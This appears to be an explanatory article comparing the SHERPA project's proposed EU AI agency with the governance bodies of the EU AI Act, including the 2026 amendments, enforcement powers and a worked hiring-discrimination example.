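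Because the agency could not have fined companies or required paperwork, it would have added few costs for small firms by itself. The design also offered them sandboxes and a voice on the Advisory Committee. The DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small digital companies, argued in *The case for an EU AI Agency* that such a body could support innovative small firms. It was discussing a later plan in the Parliament for an independent AI office, but the point also applies to SHERPA's agency, since clear central guidance is most useful to companies that can't afford their own lawyers. The main cost would have come from the conformity criteria. If the law or a large customer had required certification, a ten-person company would have had to run the same tests as a multinational.

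Industry could have captured the agency, since regulators can come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee. To prevent this, SHERPA relied on guaranteed funding, a mixed Advisory Committee and the principles of independence and impartiality. These are useful safeguards, but the agency would have needed technical information from companies and had no power to demand it. Companies could have chosen what to share, and the article predicts that some would resist. It suggests recruiting experts for the working groups from a confederation of AI research laboratories and a public-private partnership on AI. These experts would know the technology, but some might depend on the industry for money or future jobs. A written rule on conflicts of interest would have protected the agency better than general principles, but the article doesn't include one.

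A certificate without penalties behind it can falsely reassure people, and the agency could not have imposed any. It would have monitored certification schemes, so it might have noticed if certified hiring programs kept rejecting women, but it could only have reported the problem and recommended a remedy. If the employer in the example had bought certified software, the certificate could even have made the woman's position worse, because the employer could have cited it as evidence that the software was fair. The certificate could have protected her only if another authority had the power to withdraw it and stop the employer from using the software.

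## How does the proposal compare with what the EU AI Act created?

The EU still has no independent agency for AI. The AI Act gives national authorities and the European Commission the power to stop an unlawful system, with several advisory bodies to help them. Together, these bodies do most of what SHERPA wanted its agency to do. Some can also impose fines, which the agency could not have done.

### The Board in the 2021 draft

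The Commission published its draft of the Act in April 2021, about six months after SHERPA's proposal. The draft included a European Artificial Intelligence Board, which Stahl and colleagues compared with the agency they proposed. The Commission would have chaired the Board, called its meetings and prepared its agenda. The other members would have been the member states and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The Commission expected the Board to need five full-time staff.

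Like SHERPA's agency, the Board would have given advice but not made rules. Stahl and colleagues checked their 13 tasks against the draft and judged that the Board's remit covered six, partly covered two and could be read to cover three. The other two, benchmarks for enforcement and a risk alert system, were missing.

This count is generous to the Board. Stahl and colleagues treated recommending new laws to the Parliament, the Council and the Commission as covered. But the draft only let the Board give opinions on implementing the Act, as part of its assistance to the Commission. They objected to that limit themselves in the first of their four recommendations:

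- make the Board more independent of the Commission, and let it support the Parliament and Council too
- give more EU bodies a seat, and set up permanent committees of outside experts, for example on ethics, science and human rights
- widen its tasks, for instance to include general guidance for legislators, industry and the public
- adopt working principles such as impartiality, transparency and respect for human rights

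These changes would have made the Board more like SHERPA's agency, but it would still have had no power over companies.

### The Parliament's independent office

The Parliament went further in its negotiating position of June 2023. It wanted to replace the Board with an AI Office, an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The national supervisory authorities would have held most of the seats on the Office's management board, alongside the Commission, the Data Protection Supervisor and the EU agencies for cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

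The Parliament's proposed office was much closer to SHERPA's plan, since it would mainly have advised and coordinated. The two differed mainly in who would run them. Stahl and colleagues had wanted their agency to be "more than a gathering of national regulators", but the Parliament's office would largely have been such a gathering.

In December 2023, the Parliament and the Council agreed to keep the AI Office's name but not its independence. The Commission set up the office within its own administration by a decision of 24 January 2024, and the Board returned as a separate body of member states. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, includes a definition under which every reference to the AI Office means the Commission, so a fine from the AI Office is a fine from the Commission.

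An advantage of this arrangement was that the office needed no founding law of its own, so it existed almost five months before the EU formally adopted the Act.

### Who does SHERPA's thirteen tasks now?

Six kinds of body now share the work:

- The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and some of the systems built on them.
- The AI Board has one representative from each member state and advises the Commission and national authorities.
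- A scientific panel of independent experts supports enforcement and can warn the AI Office about dangerous models.
- An advisory forum brings in companies, civil society and academics.
- National competent authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. They include market surveillance authorities, which check products that are on sale or in use, and notifying authorities, which approve and monitor outside assessors.
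- National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain information about AI systems under Article 77.

The table sets the 13 tasks against the 2021 draft, as Stahl and colleagues judged it, and against the Act as amended in 2026.

| SHERPA's task | Board in the 2021 draft | The Act now |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend changes in the law | Covered | Board advises on reviewing the Act |
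| Identify red lines | Partly covered | The Act contains bans; Board advises on revising them |
| Give general guidance | Covered | Commission, Board and national authorities |
| Set enforcement benchmarks | Missing | No body has this specific task |
| Advise public bodies on ethics and human rights | Covered | No single body |
| Run a risk alert system | Missing | National authorities, Commission and scientific panel |
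| Coordinate national authorities | Possibly covered | Board and AI Office |
| Write criteria for conformity assessment | Possibly covered | Mainly European standards organisations |
| Monitor assessment schemes | Partly covered | Notifying authorities and a Board subgroup |
| Promote dialogue and training | Covered | Board, advisory forum, Commission and member states |
| Avoid overlap with other EU work | Covered | Board and Commission |
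| Promote sandboxes | Covered | Member states and AI Office |
| Promote the EU's approach abroad | Possibly covered | Commission, with the Board's advice |

Risk alerts were missing in 2021, and the Act provides for them more fully than SHERPA did. SHERPA's system covered only risks to life and health. Under the Act, a "serious incident" can also be a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring program could count. The company that supplies a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and the national authority must notify the Commission immediately.

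The AI Act only partly provides for enforcement benchmarks. The Board can recommend ways to apply the law consistently and contribute to benchmarks for understanding the Act's concepts, but it is not required to specify, for example, how large a gap between men's and women's success rates should trigger an investigation.

Under the Act, standards organisations, not an agency, write most of the criteria for conformity assessment. They know how to write technical specifications, but deciding how much bias is acceptable is also an ethical and political choice. The Act has no permanent committee on ethics. It mentions the EU's ethical guidelines as a possible source for voluntary codes of conduct, the kind of arrangement Rodrigues thought insufficient by itself.

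The legislators only partly met the four recommendations. A member state now chairs the Board. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it also provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The forum and the panel bring in outsiders, and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a permanent seat on the forum. However, the Commission appoints the forum's other members and selects the panel's experts, and the forum gives opinions only when the Board or the Commission asks for them. The Board's tasks have grown to 15, but they don't include advising the Parliament. The only working principles the Act sets for the Board are objectivity and impartiality.

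### What changed in 2026

The European Commission proposed amending the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 19 November 2025. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026 and were the first formal amendments to the Act, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators said this was because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

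They also strengthened the AI Office. It now has exclusive responsibility for supervising two groups of AI systems, with some exceptions such as systems used in policing and border control:

- systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine

For these systems, the AI Office can inspect premises, copy records, demand explanations and make a company's promises binding. It can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for using AI in a way the Act prohibits. For most other breaches the limit is €15 million or 3%. It can also impose daily penalties until a company cooperates.

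The AI Office normally has five years from the end of an infringement to act. In October, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that, under draft rules, six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If an infringement ended in March 2027, a step taken in March 2031 would move the deadline from 2032 to 2036. This would help a small office pursue a large company through a long investigation.

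The change to Article 77 is more mixed. Previously, an equality body could request documents under the Act and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. It must now send the request to that authority, which must get the documents from the company if necessary. The new wording covers more than the listed high-risk uses and requires equality bodies and the authorities to help each other. But requests under the Act now depend on an authority that may be short of staff. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

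The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and sets overly demanding requirements for high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly bought time. That fairly describes the postponement, which leaves most of the requirements as they were, but not the AI Office's new powers, which change who enforces the law against some of the largest companies.

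### The hiring case under the Act

If the employer in the earlier example were hiring today, in December 2026, the rejected woman would get little help from the Act. Its high-risk rules do not yet apply to hiring software, so she would still have to rely mainly on equality and data protection law.

She might have to even after December 2027. The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules began to apply, unless their design changes significantly, so the developer could keep selling new copies of the same biased program to private employers. If the buyer were a public authority, the developer and the authority would have until August 2030 to comply.

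Suppose instead that the developer launches the software in 2028. It must first assess whether the software meets the Act's requirements. It can do this itself, because the Act currently involves outside assessors for only one of the listed uses, biometric systems such as facial recognition. A careless developer could miss the bias at this stage.

After the employer rejects her, the woman can ask it to explain what part the software played and the main reasons for the decision. This would help her find out whether a program was involved, but it would probably not tell her how much better the men did, because the explanation concerns her own application and the discrimination shows up only across the whole group of applicants.

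She can also complain to the market surveillance authority. This is the clearest improvement on SHERPA's design, which had no route for individual complaints. The authority must take her complaint into account, though the Act does not entitle her to a ruling on her own case. The authority can demand the data used to train and test the software and, if other methods fail, its source code. The national equality body can ask for the documents too and, if they aren't enough, request a technical test.

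If the authority finds that the software breaks the rules, it can give the developer up to 15 working days to fix the problem or withdraw the product. If the developer does neither, the authority can ban the software in its own country and notify the other member states. If one of them or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified. If it was, every member state has to restrict the software, whereas SHERPA's agency could only have recommended that they do so.

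The authority may also act against software that meets all the Act's requirements but still threatens fundamental rights, even if the software has a certificate. This matters because a developer could follow every technical standard and still sell a program that treats women unfairly.

For most breaches, a large developer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, which is 3% of its turnover. For small firms the lower of the two limits applies, so one with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. The woman would receive none of this money and would still have to go to court for compensation, probably under equality law.

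Her case becomes more complicated if the same company made the hiring software and the general-purpose model behind it. The AI Office would then supervise the developer, while the national authority would still supervise the employer. If the national authority suspected the developer, it could ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office would have to answer within four months, but could refuse if it gave reasons.

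### Did SHERPA influence the Act?

SHERPA's comments to the Parliament and its consultation on the agency reached people who make EU law. The project also published an interview with Karen Melchior, a Danish member of the European Parliament from the liberal Renew Europe group, about its recommendations for binding rules and an independent agency. The interview shows that she knew of the proposal, but not that she supported it or that it changed any part of the Act.

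The resemblance between the agency and the Parliament's AI Office is also weak evidence that SHERPA influenced the Parliament. The Parliament had asked for an EU agency for robotics and AI in 2017, a year before SHERPA began. SHERPA's researchers also based much of their design on existing EU agencies, which the Parliament's staff could have copied just as easily. The same applies to sandboxes, expert panels and conformity assessment, which were all familiar in EU policy.

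The timing counts against SHERPA having had a strong influence on the Commission. SHERPA's proposal was available to the Commission for about six months before it published a draft Act with a Board that it would chair itself. Stahl and colleagues compared the two designs only after the draft came out. The final Act moved toward some of their recommendations, but many other people were asking for similar changes. Better evidence of influence would be an amendment, committee report or negotiator's account that credits SHERPA with a particular provision.

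### Should the EU create an agency now?

Few of the advisory tasks SHERPA proposed for its agency still need a new body, so people who want an agency today mostly want one that enforces the law. Bruegel, for example, wants to shield enforcement from American pressure. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Claudio Novelli and colleagues (2024) suggested that the AI Office could become a separate agency, similar to the European Medicines Agency, to give it more freedom from the Commission's politics.

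The main argument for keeping the AI Office in the Commission is coherence. The Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest platforms. If one of them builds a chatbot into its service, the Commission can consider the model, the chatbot and the platform together. A separate agency would have to coordinate with the Commission on all three. The EU would also have to pass a law to create the agency, and would have to recruit staff away from an office that has only just begun to use its powers.

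An enforcement agency would also face a legal difficulty. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the institutions can delegate to separate bodies. Later rulings have allowed agencies to take binding decisions within clear limits, so such an agency is possible. But the legislators would have to define its powers carefully, and decisions involving broad policy choices might have to stay with the Commission.

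National authorities know local employers, courts and languages, and a rejected applicant can reach them more easily than an office in Brussels. But the delays that led to the 2026 amendments suggest that they lack capacity.

The AI Office is short of people too. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, just before the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models. That is far more than the five people planned for the Board in 2021, but its job is also much larger. The amendments call for adequate resources without setting a number.

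Whether an agency would help therefore depends on why the AI Office might enforce too little. If it lacks engineers and lawyers, the EU could hire more without creating a new body. If it has the staff but holds back because a fine would cause trouble with Washington, more staff would not help, but legal separation from the Commission might. The Office has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, so it is too early to tell.

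Article 112 of the Act, which the amendments left unchanged, requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office's powers and resources by 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2029, the Commission must also report on how enforcement is organised, including the possible need for an EU agency. SHERPA would have left such a review to the Parliament, whereas the Act gives it to the Commission, which has to judge whether it should give up some of its own powers.

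It will also have less evidence than the legislators originally intended. By August 2029, authorities will have been enforcing the rules on hiring software for 20 months, instead of the three years planned before the postponement.
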